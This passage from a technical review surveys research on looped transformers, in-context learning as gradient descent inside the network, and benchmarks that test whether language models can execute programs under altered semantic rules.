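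To see how the networks solve the task, Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to read each intermediate node from the residual stream just before the answer. They counted a node as readable when the probe beat one trained on shuffled labels by at least 50 percentage points. The next table gives the first layer at which each node was readable on four-hop questions, in one run of each kind.

| Network | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
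|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, learning rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, with middle layers also trained | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped network, the nodes become readable gradually, at roughly one hop per pass. In the ordinary network, almost nothing is readable for 25 layers, and then all the hops appear in the last few. The pace in the looped network also changes with the number of passes. On eight-hop questions, a two-layer block run 16 times took about one hop per pass in two of three runs and finished early, while an eight-layer block run four times made several hops in each pass. The other run of the two-layer block answered 99% of questions correctly although hops 2 to 7 never became readable, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the intermediate hops can be read.

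Activation patching showed that the network uses the information the probes detected. Sesodia and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same links but different starting nodes. Partway through processing one prompt, they replaced the activations around the answer with those from the other. The remaining passes then finished the copied walk. In two of the three runs they examined most closely, this happened every time from the second pass onwards. In the third run, it happened every time from the sixth pass onwards.

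### The list as a small program

The list of links is both data and a program. Each link works as an instruction, such as "from 3, go to 11", and the whole list describes a machine whose only state is its current node. The starting node and the number of hops are the input. Sixteen nodes can form about 1.3 trillion circles, so the network can't have a separate circuit for each one. It runs lists that weren't in its training data, and changing the list changes the function it computes.

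This is a trained version of two parts of an interpreter, instruction lookup and a repeated execution step, but it has only one kind of instruction. The program can't store a result, do arithmetic or choose between two operations, and the network can only use lists of links.

Another patching experiment casts doubt on whether the network cleanly separates the program from its current state. If the activations recorded only "now at node 6", copying them into a prompt with different links should make the network continue from node 6 along the new links. In four of the five runs of the four-layer block, it did so no more often than chance. In the fifth, it did so at most 19% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The copied activations may record a position in the original shuffled list, which would be the wrong position in another list, or they may already include information about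 the route ahead. Either way, these networks would do badly on a composition test that began a walk with one program and finished it with another.

### A speed set by the training budget

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked which algorithm a looped network learns when several are possible. In their main task, each input symbol stands for a rearrangement, such as a way of shuffling four cards. After each symbol, the network must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The 24 ways to shuffle four cards form what mathematicians call a group, as do the 120 ways to shuffle five, so the task is to compute a group product.

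A network could compute the products one at a time, which takes 32 steps for 32 symbols. It could also combine neighbouring symbols into pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, takes five rounds for 32 symbols. Some groups, including the shuffles of four cards, also have shortcuts whose depth does not depend on the length of the input.

To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues defined the convergence time τ(n, i) as the first pass after which the answer at position i stays the same, for an input of n symbols. They then looked at how the largest τ changes with n. It stays constant for a shortcut, grows with log n for a parallel scan and grows in proportion to n for serial steps. As a check, they built a version of another task in which symbol i became visible only at pass i, which forces the network to work serially. The measured convergence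 time grew by exactly one pass per symbol.

When networks could see all the symbols from the start, they still worked serially if they learned the task. The answers were correct up to some position, and each pass moved this frontier forward by a fixed number of positions, v. The speed depended on T, the number of passes the network had during training. These are typical speeds for shuffles of four cards:

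| Passes allowed for n symbols | Speed needed to finish in time | Speed measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Training produced a frontier that moved at a speed of v ≈ n/T, just fast enough to finish. This rule did not always hold. On a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects, networks that needed a speed of 4 reached only about 2.5. On parity, the speed never fell below about one position per pass, however many passes were available. Zhang and colleagues also note that they did not search for faster solutions that training might have found equally easily, so the rule describes the observed speeds but does not explain them.

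The rule does make a useful prediction about extra passes. One set of networks had about eight passes for 32 symbols in training and learned a speed of about 2, so they should need 16 passes to finish. Their average accuracy was 69% with eight passes and 97% with 16. Accuracy fell to 78% with 48 passes, a common failure called overthinking.

Sharing weights affected which algorithm the networks could learn. Zhang and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters and 12 layers of depth, but different amounts of repetition, on chaining rearrangements from the group of 60. Fully looped networks could learn the task, but ordinary networks did not, and neither did any of the nine networks with three, four or six distinct sets of layers. When looped networks had one pass per symbol, only 8 of 22 learned the task from scratch. Training that started from a successful network worked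 in all four attempts, even with fewer passes per symbol, and the network's speed rose from 1 to 2 to match.

### What the late passes can't reveal

Zhang and colleagues prove that once the activations in a loop have stopped changing, skipping a pass or comparing what the same layer does on successive passes does not show whether each pass performs a separate step. The skipping test assumes that if every pass performs a separate step, leaving one out should cause an error.

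Let G be the function that one pass computes on a given input. Suppose the network reaches a fixed point, meaning activations h\* for which G(h\*) = h\*. Every later pass then also returns h\*, so skipping some of these passes doesn't change the answer, and their attention patterns and features are identical. This is true whether the network ran a long algorithm in the early passes and then stopped, or had no distinct steps at all.

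Their experiments support this. They trained 64 networks on two simple tasks until every network was perfect on inputs of the training length. On longer inputs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 networks with enough solved examples to test, skipping a single pass never made a correct answer wrong. The similarity between successive passes was almost unrelated to how well a network handled longer inputs. Measures taken before the activations settled, such as whether the frontier reached the end of the input in time, were much better predictors.

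### Repeating an operation and interpreting a program

A loop that carries out one step per pass may still be a fixed program, like the parity program compiled with ALTA. Whether it is closer to an interpreter depends on how much of the procedure comes from the prompt, which differs between these three tasks:

| Task | In the prompt | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Links | The links, the start and the number of hops | How to follow a link |
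| Group products | A sequence of rearrangements | The result of combining any two |
| Chains of facts | A starting entity and a sequence of relations | The facts, and how to look them up |

The group-product network is the closest to a fixed program in a loop, because it always multiplies the running result by the next symbol. It works on new sequences of symbols, which could be called instructions, but every sequence uses the same multiplication table, and a user can't define a new table.

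Another experiment by Kohli and colleagues used chains of facts, which look more like programs. Each question names an entity and lists up to 40 relations to follow, such as "performer, spouse, birthplace". Each relation is one hop, and there are 10 to choose from. That allows a trillion possible sequences of 12 relations, but the training data contained only about 15,000 questions of each length. A network trained with eight passes learned questions of up to 16 hops, and extra passes at test time extended this to 24. A network trained with a varying number of passes needed over 1.3 million updates to get to four hops but very few more to get to 19, as one would expect if it had learned a reusable step. Too many extra passes again made the answers worse. The weights also store the meaning of each relation, so this network has a small fixed instruction set. By contrast, the link-following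 network's prompt can define any set of links, but the network's only operation is to follow them.

Neither result shows that the loop can change what it does from one pass to the next. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this directly in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. They trained a two-layer block to follow eight links in six passes, froze its weights and let it finish those passes. They then trained two linear maps to adjust the activations before one extra pass, one to make that pass advance by one more link and the other to make it advance by two. On new graphs, the extra pass gave the right node 99.6% of the time with the first map and 98.2% with the second. The maps work on each token separately, so they can't look up a link themselves, and the frozen block must do that.

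The attention patterns at least partly determine whether the network follows one link or two. When Wu and colleagues exchanged these patterns between the two kinds of run, the network's target switched. The activations entering the block can therefore act like an operation code, the part of a processor instruction that specifies the operation to perform.

There are good reasons not to call the block an interpreter, though. The researchers trained the maps, and changing the block's training changed which operations the maps could select. This suggests that a map selects from a small set of operations already in the weights. The maps also composed poorly. Applying the one-link map twice worked 93.6% of the time, but eight passes with a mixture of the two maps gave the right answer only 10.1% of the time.

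### Looped language models

These small networks were trained on tasks that need many steps. Companies and universities have also trained looped transformers on ordinary text, partly in the hope that extra passes will allow latent reasoning, or working through a problem in the activations instead of in writing. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, runs two layers, then a block of four layers many times, then two final layers. It receives the prompt again at every pass through the block. The 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro runs all 24 of its layers four times and receives the prompt only at the start. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, reports that extra passes dramatically improve the model's performance on reasoning tasks.

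In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four such models over successive passes. In Huginn and two others, the output of each layer in the block soon reaches a fixed point, where it stops changing from one pass to the next. The activations still change from layer to layer, but they follow the same cycle on every pass. Each layer therefore receives the same input each time, so it computes the same attention pattern and reads from the same tokens. Ouro doesn't settle, although its attention patterns are similar across the first eight passes.

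The cycle often resembles a whole ordinary language model. Such models tend to mix information between tokens in early layers, build a useful representation in the middle and refine the next-token prediction near the end. On every pass, Ouro goes through a series of stages much like those in Meta's Llama models. Huginn's stages also repeat, but Blayney and colleagues found no ordinary model with matching stages.

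An interpreter that is still running can't be at a fixed point, because at least its record of the next instruction has to change. Once Huginn settles, its remaining passes therefore don't carry out further instructions. But the proof about late passes applies here too, so we can't infer from the cycle whether the earlier passes ran a program.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models and found that in six of them, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer were already final after one pass. This leaves later passes less room to carry out further steps than in Huginn, where 33% were final after one pass and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes. Harder mathematics problems did not noticeably change how the predictions developed in any of the models, which counts against a mechanism that does more work for longer procedures.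 However, many tokens in a written answer are easy to predict whatever the problem, so these averages could hide a few tokens that need several steps.

Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). To answer 2 × 3 + 1, a model that reasoned in steps should first favour 6 and then 7. For 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, they used its own output layers to convert the activations after each pass into token scores. The scores for the intermediate result and the final answer rose together in the early passes, with the final answer ahead. On a set of school mathematics problems, going from 4 passes to 32 raised accuracy only from 3.11% to 4.93% when the model had to answer directly. With written reasoning, it scored 24.87% under strict marking.

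Lu and colleagues do not rule out latent reasoning that their methods could not detect. Results from Sesodia and colleagues support this possibility. When they read their small networks through the output layers, they saw every hop in only one run for each number of passes, while trained probes found the hops in most runs. But *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that probes can also miss information that is present or seem to find a computation that did not happen. An ordinary probe could barely read a digit copied from the question at the last token of a prompt, although comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed it was present. Almost any word in the question left a similar trace, so a probe that seems to find a computed sum may be reading the numbers that went into it. With stricter tests, Shalev Merin found a faint sign of an unwritten intermediate sum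 in Ouro, but could not establish that the model used it.

The clearest evidence of separate steps in a large looped model comes from questions about facts given in the prompt. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) gave two Ouro models of different sizes lists of facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then asked for the colour in Bob's box. After one pass, both models nearly always answered correctly when asked only which box Bob had or only what was in box D. The smaller model answered the combined question correctly 58.3% of the time after one pass and 93.8% after three.

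Mu and Wang then copied the attention queries at the last token, which determine what the model looks up, from the third pass into the first. This corrected 90% of the questions that the smaller model had got wrong after one pass and right after three, and 97% of those for the larger model. Queries from a different question corrected 21–24%, about what guessing among four colours would give. When the queries came from a prompt in which Bob had another box, both models most often gave the colour that the new prompt listed for that box (45–48% of cases), and gave the old prompt's answer in only 8–13%. The later queries therefore seem to carry the result of one lookup, something like "look in box D", which directs the next.

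On questions about real passages of text, the same transplant corrected 34% of the larger model's errors, compared with 19% when the queries came from another question. It had almost no effect in the smaller model. Even in the artificial lists, the procedure has only two lookups. A prompt that specified a longer series of different operations would better test whether Ouro's passes can run a program.

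## In-context learning as a learning algorithm run inside the network

Gradient descent, the standard method for training a model, starts with a guess at the model's weights, measures the error on some examples, changes the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Several researchers have proposed that transformers do something like this internally when they learn a task from examples in a prompt. On this view, the forward pass (the computation that turns an input into an output) fits a small model to those examples and applies it to the query. The transformer would then both produce a program, the fitted model, and run it.

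### One gradient step from one attention layer

The simplest case is linear regression. Each of N examples pairs a vector x_i with a number y_i, and the task is to find weights w such that w · x_i is close to y_i. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The usual measure of error is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

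Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i

If w starts at zero, the new weights are (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for a query x_q is

(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

An attention head can compute this sum with x_i as the keys, x_q as the query and y_i as the values. It scores each example by x_i · x_q, multiplies the score by y_i and adds up the results. This requires linear attention, which uses the scores without applying softmax.

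Suppose the hidden rule is w = (2, 3), so the answer is twice the first number plus three times the second. With η/N = 1, one step gives:

| Examples | Query | Calculation | Prediction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3 | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 5 | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 5 × 1 | 5 | 3 |

In the first row, the inputs are at right angles, so each example affects only one of the two weights. In the second row, the inputs overlap. Part of the 5 comes from the first number, but a single step adds the whole 5 to both weights, so the fitted weights are (7, 5) instead of (2, 3).

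More steps can correct this if they are small enough. With η/N = 1, the second step overshoots to (−5, −2) and later steps increase the error. With η/N = 0.5, the prediction starts at 2.5 and reaches 2.85 after ten steps and 2.98 after twenty.

A faster remedy is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that corrects for the overlap. The ideal matrix is the inverse of Σ x_i x_iᵀ, which here turns (7, 5) into (2, 3) in one step. But that matrix depends on the examples in the prompt, and a layer's weights are the same for every prompt, so they can only store a preconditioner that suits the average prompt. As an alternative to gradient descent, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives weights with which linear attention computes the exact least-squares answer to a simple regression task.

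### What trained networks compute

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, derived this link between one attention layer and one gradient step, and tested whether training finds it. Their construction also works for several steps. Each layer subtracts from every y_i the part that the latest step explains, so the next layer works on what is left.

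Researchers trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers, and compared it with one gradient step on 10,000 new problems, using the best step size they could find. The two methods' predictions were almost the same and changed with the query in almost the same way. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with weights constructed to perform the gradient step gave a network that performed just as well. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse by the same amount. This suggests that they use the same algorithm, because two different algorithms would be less likely to fail in the same way on unfamiliar problems, even if both were accurate on familiar ones.

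Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent. They matched a variant that also rewrites the inputs at each step, replacing x_j with (I − γXXᵀ)x_j, where X is the matrix of all the inputs and γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which is a form of preconditioning. For a network with five different layers, von Oswald and colleagues had to fit a separate step size and γ to each layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked for this network, so the evidence is only that it behaves like the algorithm. The match was also worse with ordinary softmax attention and layer normalisation.

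These experiments put x_i and y_i in the same token, but a real prompt presents them one after the other. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, the first layer of a two-layer network learned to copy each pair into a single token, and the second learned to take one gradient step. Induction heads depend on a similar copying stage.

Language models also differ from these networks in that nobody trains them specifically to solve regression problems. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest sequences, each item was the previous one multiplied by a matrix that differed between sequences, so a good prediction required an estimate of the matrix. In their theory, an early layer must combine information from neighbouring items. After training,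 a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

They call the result a mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for an optimiser that training produces inside a network. The inner objective here is the prediction error on the sequence so far. The parameters the mesa-optimiser fits are in the transformer's activations, not its weights.

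### When training finds gradient descent

Theorists have proved part of this for simplified networks. Ahn et al. (2023) and Zhang et al. (2023) showed that the best single linear attention layer for random regression problems performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Gatmiry, Saunshi et al. (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, extended this to a layer that runs L times. With enough examples in each prompt, the best such layer performs L steps, with a preconditioner close to the inverse of the inputs' average covariance matrix. They also proved that training approaches this solution, but only for a restricted form of the weights and for inputs that vary equally and independently in all directions.

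In their experiments, networks trained with two or five passes kept improving when run for many more, even on inputs with a different covariance. Zhang and colleagues' group-product networks got worse with too many passes, but gradient descent stops changing the fitted model once it explains every example, because no error is left to correct. The right answer is therefore a fixed point. The proof covers inputs whose variance in every direction is less than twice its training value. With larger variance, the steps can overshoot, as they did in the example with η/N = 1.

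Training on next-token prediction produces gradient descent less reliably. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer linear transformer on sequences in which every coordinate has its own hidden multiplier of size 1. They proved that the trained model performs one step of gradient descent if the first item in each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, such as a normal distribution with independent coordinates. Without such a condition, training generally produces something other than plain gradient descent.

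Even when the network learns the gradient step, it can't predict these sequences correctly if the first item comes from a standard normal distribution. One gradient step estimates each multiplier as its true value times the square of that coordinate's starting value, up to a constant. The starting values vary between sequences, so no fixed step size is right for all sequences.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) says the construction becomes online gradient descent in language models, where tokens can't attend to later ones. This version processes examples in order, with a step size that never shrinks, and may never converge on the best answer.

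A network can also write out the steps of a learning algorithm in its output. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), a single attention layer learns an update rule for the regression weights, and the model applies the rule once per step of written reasoning. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026), a similar model trained on written-out runs of gradient descent reproduces the algorithm on new tasks. Both papers analyse simplified regression models, not language models.

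### Context as a change to the weights

A more recent line of work makes a claim about almost any transformer. Let a be the vector that a feed-forward layer would receive for the query without the rest of the prompt, let δ be what the prompt adds to it, and let W be the layer's first weight matrix. Then

W(a + δ) = (W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²) a

because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². The left side is what the layer computes with the prompt. The right side is what it would compute without the prompt if someone added the matrix Wδaᵀ/‖a‖² to its weights. That matrix has rank one, so the prompt has the same effect as a small, simple change to W.

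Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved this and extended it to deep networks in *Learning without training*. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) worked out the corresponding weight changes for current architectures and tested them in pretrained Gemma 3 and Falcon models. With the changed weights and no prompt, the models produced almost exactly the same token scores as the original models with the prompt.

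The result is exact but reveals little about what the models have learned, because the equation holds for any weights, including random ones, and the network never computes the changed weights. The change also depends on the query, so Goldwaser and colleagues had to recalculate it for every new token, using activations from a run that included the prompt. By contrast, the adapters in *Program-as-Weights* stay the same for every input, so it makes sense to call them stored programs.

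Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of successive prompt tokens as a series of gradient steps, but they acknowledge that this is partly algebra. Any series of changes to a matrix has this form if one can choose a new loss function for each step. They offer two results from small regression networks as evidence that the changes are meaningful. In the first, the changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples and reduced the error in a similar way. In the second, one fixed change fitted to as many as 100 queries also worked well on new queries with the same prompt. A fixed change that did the same in a language model would be much closer to a stored program.

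### Learning a task or recognising one

The main objection is that nearly all the evidence that in-context learning works by gradient descent comes from small networks trained on regression. Language models might use examples only to recognise a task they already know. Someone who sees three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" already knows what a positive review is, and only has to learn that the task is to judge sentiment using those two words. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) that, under mild assumptions, if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than about learning it.

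Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the objection on LLaMA-7B. Their stronger evidence is that changing the order of the examples changes LLaMA's answers, whereas ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples and so ignores their order. Fine-tuning the model on the examples also changed its output probabilities in a different way from putting the examples in the prompt. They also point out that the gradient-descent construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. This last argument is weak, since a change of coordinates would fill in the zeros without altering the computation.

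*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) responds to the point about order by noting that gradient descent does depend on order if it takes the examples one at a time. The comparison with fine-tuning is also limited, because a transformer could be fitting a small internal model that behaves quite differently from a fine-tuned LLaMA. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

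To separate learning from recognition, Fang, Mishra and colleagues made familiar tasks unfamiliar in *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) by replacing many of the words in the inputs. In one version, each word always had the same replacement, so "love" might always become "today". In the other, the replacement was random each time, which left nothing to learn. Both versions changed the same words, so the difference in accuracy measures learning from the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on judging Amazon reviews, with 60% of the vocabulary replaced:

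| Examples in the prompt | Random replacements | Fixed replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| 20 | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| 50 | 72.5% | 82.6% |

With 20 examples, fixed replacements gave higher accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, though the gain was often only a few percentage points. The gain was no larger in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion-parameter one. The models therefore learn something from the prompt, but the results don't show how. They might decode the replacements or simply learn that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews.

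Recognition and learning also seem to depend on different attention heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looked for heads that push the model towards the set of possible labels and heads that favour the correct label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

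They then scrambled the letters in the example texts, so the examples no longer showed which texts went with which labels. Removing the learning heads now barely affected performance, while removing the recognition heads still reduced it greatly. However, the learning heads attend mostly to the query's own text. In the one-step construction, the head that matters attends to the examples, so the learning heads are not simply performing that step.

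Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, suggest instead that examples improve performance by helping a model recall text it memorised in training. Where examples improved performance, the improvement was strongly correlated with the amount of memorised text the model recalled. But memorisation can't explain all in-context learning. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that Pythia models can continue patterns made of random tokens, which are very unlikely to have appeared in their training text. The models did worse when the tokens were rare, so Niu and colleagues also reject the idea that the models run an independent symbolic algorithm. A learning algorithm that worked on the tokens' vectors might have the same weakness, because training adjusts the vectors of rare tokens less often.

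The balance between using stored answers and learning from the prompt can also shift during training. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) model this balance as a gate that chooses between a predictor based on the weights and one based on the context. They use this model to explain why in-context learning can appear during training and later fade. They also produced similar behaviour in a full language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts.

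*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) compares in-context learning in several language models to a different learning rule, policy gradient, which trains a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The prompts contained earlier answers with their scores. The models' outputs shifted towards the high-scoring answers, and attention to an answer was strongly correlated with its score. The mathematical match to policy gradient is exact only under simplifying conditions, and a model could produce both effects just by imitating the best answers. None of these experiments shows that a pretrained language model fits a model to its prompt by gradient descent.

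### A fixed program that produces a small one

In the regression networks, the learning algorithm is a fixed program because the network's weights apply the same update rule to every prompt. The rule fits a model, which is data that later computation executes. If p is the fitted model's weights and x is the query, then calculating p · x has the form I(p, x).

The separation is clearest in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, where the current estimate of the weights, w, has its own column in the input. Overwriting that column would replace the program and leave everything else unchanged. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, no single vector contains w. But linear attention gives the same result whether a head scores the examples one by one or first adds them up into Σ y_i x_i and then multiplies by the query, so whether the program is the examples or their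 sum is partly a matter of description.

This is a very limited interpreter. It can run infinitely many linear functions that were never in the training data, so it does more than select from a stored list. But its programs are only lists of coefficients, with no branches or intermediate results, and running one takes a single multiplication by the query. Extra layers or passes improve the fitted coefficients but do not allow longer programs.

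Feed-forward layers can make these programs more useful. von Oswald and colleagues placed one before the attention layer, and the network could then fit sine waves, because it fitted a linear model to learned features of x instead of to x itself. A language model has far richer features. If one of them already measured how positive a review is, fitting a linear model to a few labelled reviews would mostly mean finding the coefficient for that feature, so learning the task would be nearly the same computation as recognising it.

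## Can language models follow rules they have never met?

A model that correctly predicts what a Python program will do may be interpreting the program or relying on patterns learned from millions of Python examples. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the language. If the prompt defines "+" as subtraction, a general interpreter should run the new language about as well as the old one, whereas a model relying on learned patterns will answer as if "+" still meant addition. These tests can't locate a mechanism because they don't look inside the model, but they do test every part of an interpreter at once.

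### A small language with new rules

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, PLSemanticsBench. It uses a simplified version of C with whole-number variables, conditionals and loops. Each prompt contains a program and a full set of formal rules for running it, written in one of two notations. The coarser notation has 36 rules, and the finer one has 78, each for one tiny action. Finding that a loop's condition is false, for instance, can take six of the finer rules.

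The language has two altered versions. In the first, familiar symbols swap meanings: + with −, < with >, <= with >=, == (equal) with != (not equal), and "and" with "or". Multiplication, division and keywords such as `while` stay the same. In the second, letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian alphabet replace almost all the operators and keywords, and their meanings appear only in the rules.

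One of the benchmark's programs, slightly shortened here, adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8. The % sign gives the remainder after division.

```
i = 3; r = 8; sum = 0;
while (i <= r) {
  if ((i % 2) == 0) { sum = (sum + i); } else { };
  i = (i + 1);
};
```

Under the swapped rules, `<=` means "at least". Since 3 is not at least 8, the loop never starts. With the two starting numbers exchanged, the loop does run, but it counts down and subtracts the odd numbers:

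| Starting values | Right answer under the swapped rules | Answer from habit |
|---|---|---|
| i = 3, r = 8 | sum = 0 | sum = 18 |
| i = 8, r = 3 | sum = −15 | sum = 0 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation. Most matched rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly. The researchers then gave 11 models three tasks: predict the final value of every variable, list the rules that a single statement uses, and write out the full execution trace.

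The next table covers six of the models. It shows the share of short, human-written programs for which each model got every final value right using the finer notation. The researchers told Llama to write out its working. The other five are reasoning models, which are trained to do this before answering.

| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
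| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues summarise their results by saying that accuracy reaches up to 90% but falls by as much as 40–60 percentage points when the rules change or the programs become more complex. The individual results vary more widely. On swapped symbols, the DeepSeek model lost 92 points and Gemini lost one.

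For most of these models, familiar symbols with new meanings were much harder than unfamiliar symbols. The DeepSeek model could hardly have scored 77% on Caucasian Albanian letters without using their definitions, yet it almost always went wrong when familiar symbols were given new meanings. Notation also affected the results. QwQ scored 7% on swapped symbols with the finer rules but 71% with the coarser ones, although the operators had the same new meanings in both cases. QwQ was therefore able to follow the new meanings, but did so reliably only with the coarser rules.

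Even a perfect score on these tests would not prove that a model has a general interpreter. Both altered languages are the original language with different symbols, so a model could translate each program back into ordinary code and then use patterns it learned from such code. A harder test would use operations with no familiar counterpart, such as an operator that doubles the number on its left and subtracts the number on its right.

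The models did much worse on randomly generated programs, which had a median length of 794 lines. With the finer rules, Gemini's accuracy on these was 69% under ordinary rules, 39% with swapped symbols and 47% with new ones. QwQ scored 15%, 0% and 1%. The number of steps can't fully explain the drop, because Gemini got 87% right with swapped symbols on another set of programs that took nearly as many steps (a median of 180, against 190). A language model had translated that set from competition code. The random programs contain far more text and deeper nesting, and they have no recognisable purpose. A program counted as correct only if every variable was right, and Gemini's failures on the random programs were often partial. With swapped symbols, it got an average of 71% of their variables right.

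The trace task was the hardest, even though it used only the short programs, which take a median of 20 steps. Only four models produced any fully correct traces. Gemini did best, with 32% under ordinary rules and 35% under each altered version, so the altered rules do not explain its low score. It predicted the final values for these programs almost perfectly, so it often reached the right result without being able to reproduce every rule along the way. It may have made clerical mistakes in a long list, or worked out the result without applying the supplied rules one at a time.

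### Predicting errors

Those traces are long enough that a model might understand the rules and still make a mistake. In a follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), the model only has to decide whether a program will run or stop with an error and, if it stops, name the rule responsible. The researchers took 491 working programs and made five broken copies of each, with errors such as dividing by zero or using `break` outside a loop.

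They tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did best overall. With the finer rules, it got 98% of the short programs right under ordinary rules, 71% with swapped symbols and 88% with new symbols. On the random programs, it scored 90%, 57% and 57% respectively. Shorter answers raised the scores but did not remove the effect of changing the rules.

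Across all the models, new symbols reduced performance on short programs more than swapped ones did, with a median loss of 32 percentage points against 19. The first benchmark showed the opposite pattern, but the choice of errors may explain the difference. None of the five errors depends on a symbol whose meaning the swap changes, whereas the new symbols replace `break`, `continue` and the division sign.

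Swapping symbols made the models worse at detecting division by zero. Marinov and colleagues suggest that the models have a bias towards standard division, but division keeps its standard meaning in the swapped language. Another possible explanation is that a model may misread a swapped loop condition and conclude that the program never reaches the faulty line. Some other mistakes were trivial. In one five-line program, the DeepSeek model correctly identified a modulo-by-zero error but was marked wrong for citing rule 24 instead of rule 23.

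### Carrying out a plan for many steps

Running a program in an altered language requires understanding the rules and carrying them out for a long time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the second ability separately by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the totals after those words are 12 and 7.

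Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in such a task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, the figure is 693.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, without letting them write out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even for Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models also became less accurate as they went on, so the formula overestimates their chance of success if p comes from the first few steps.

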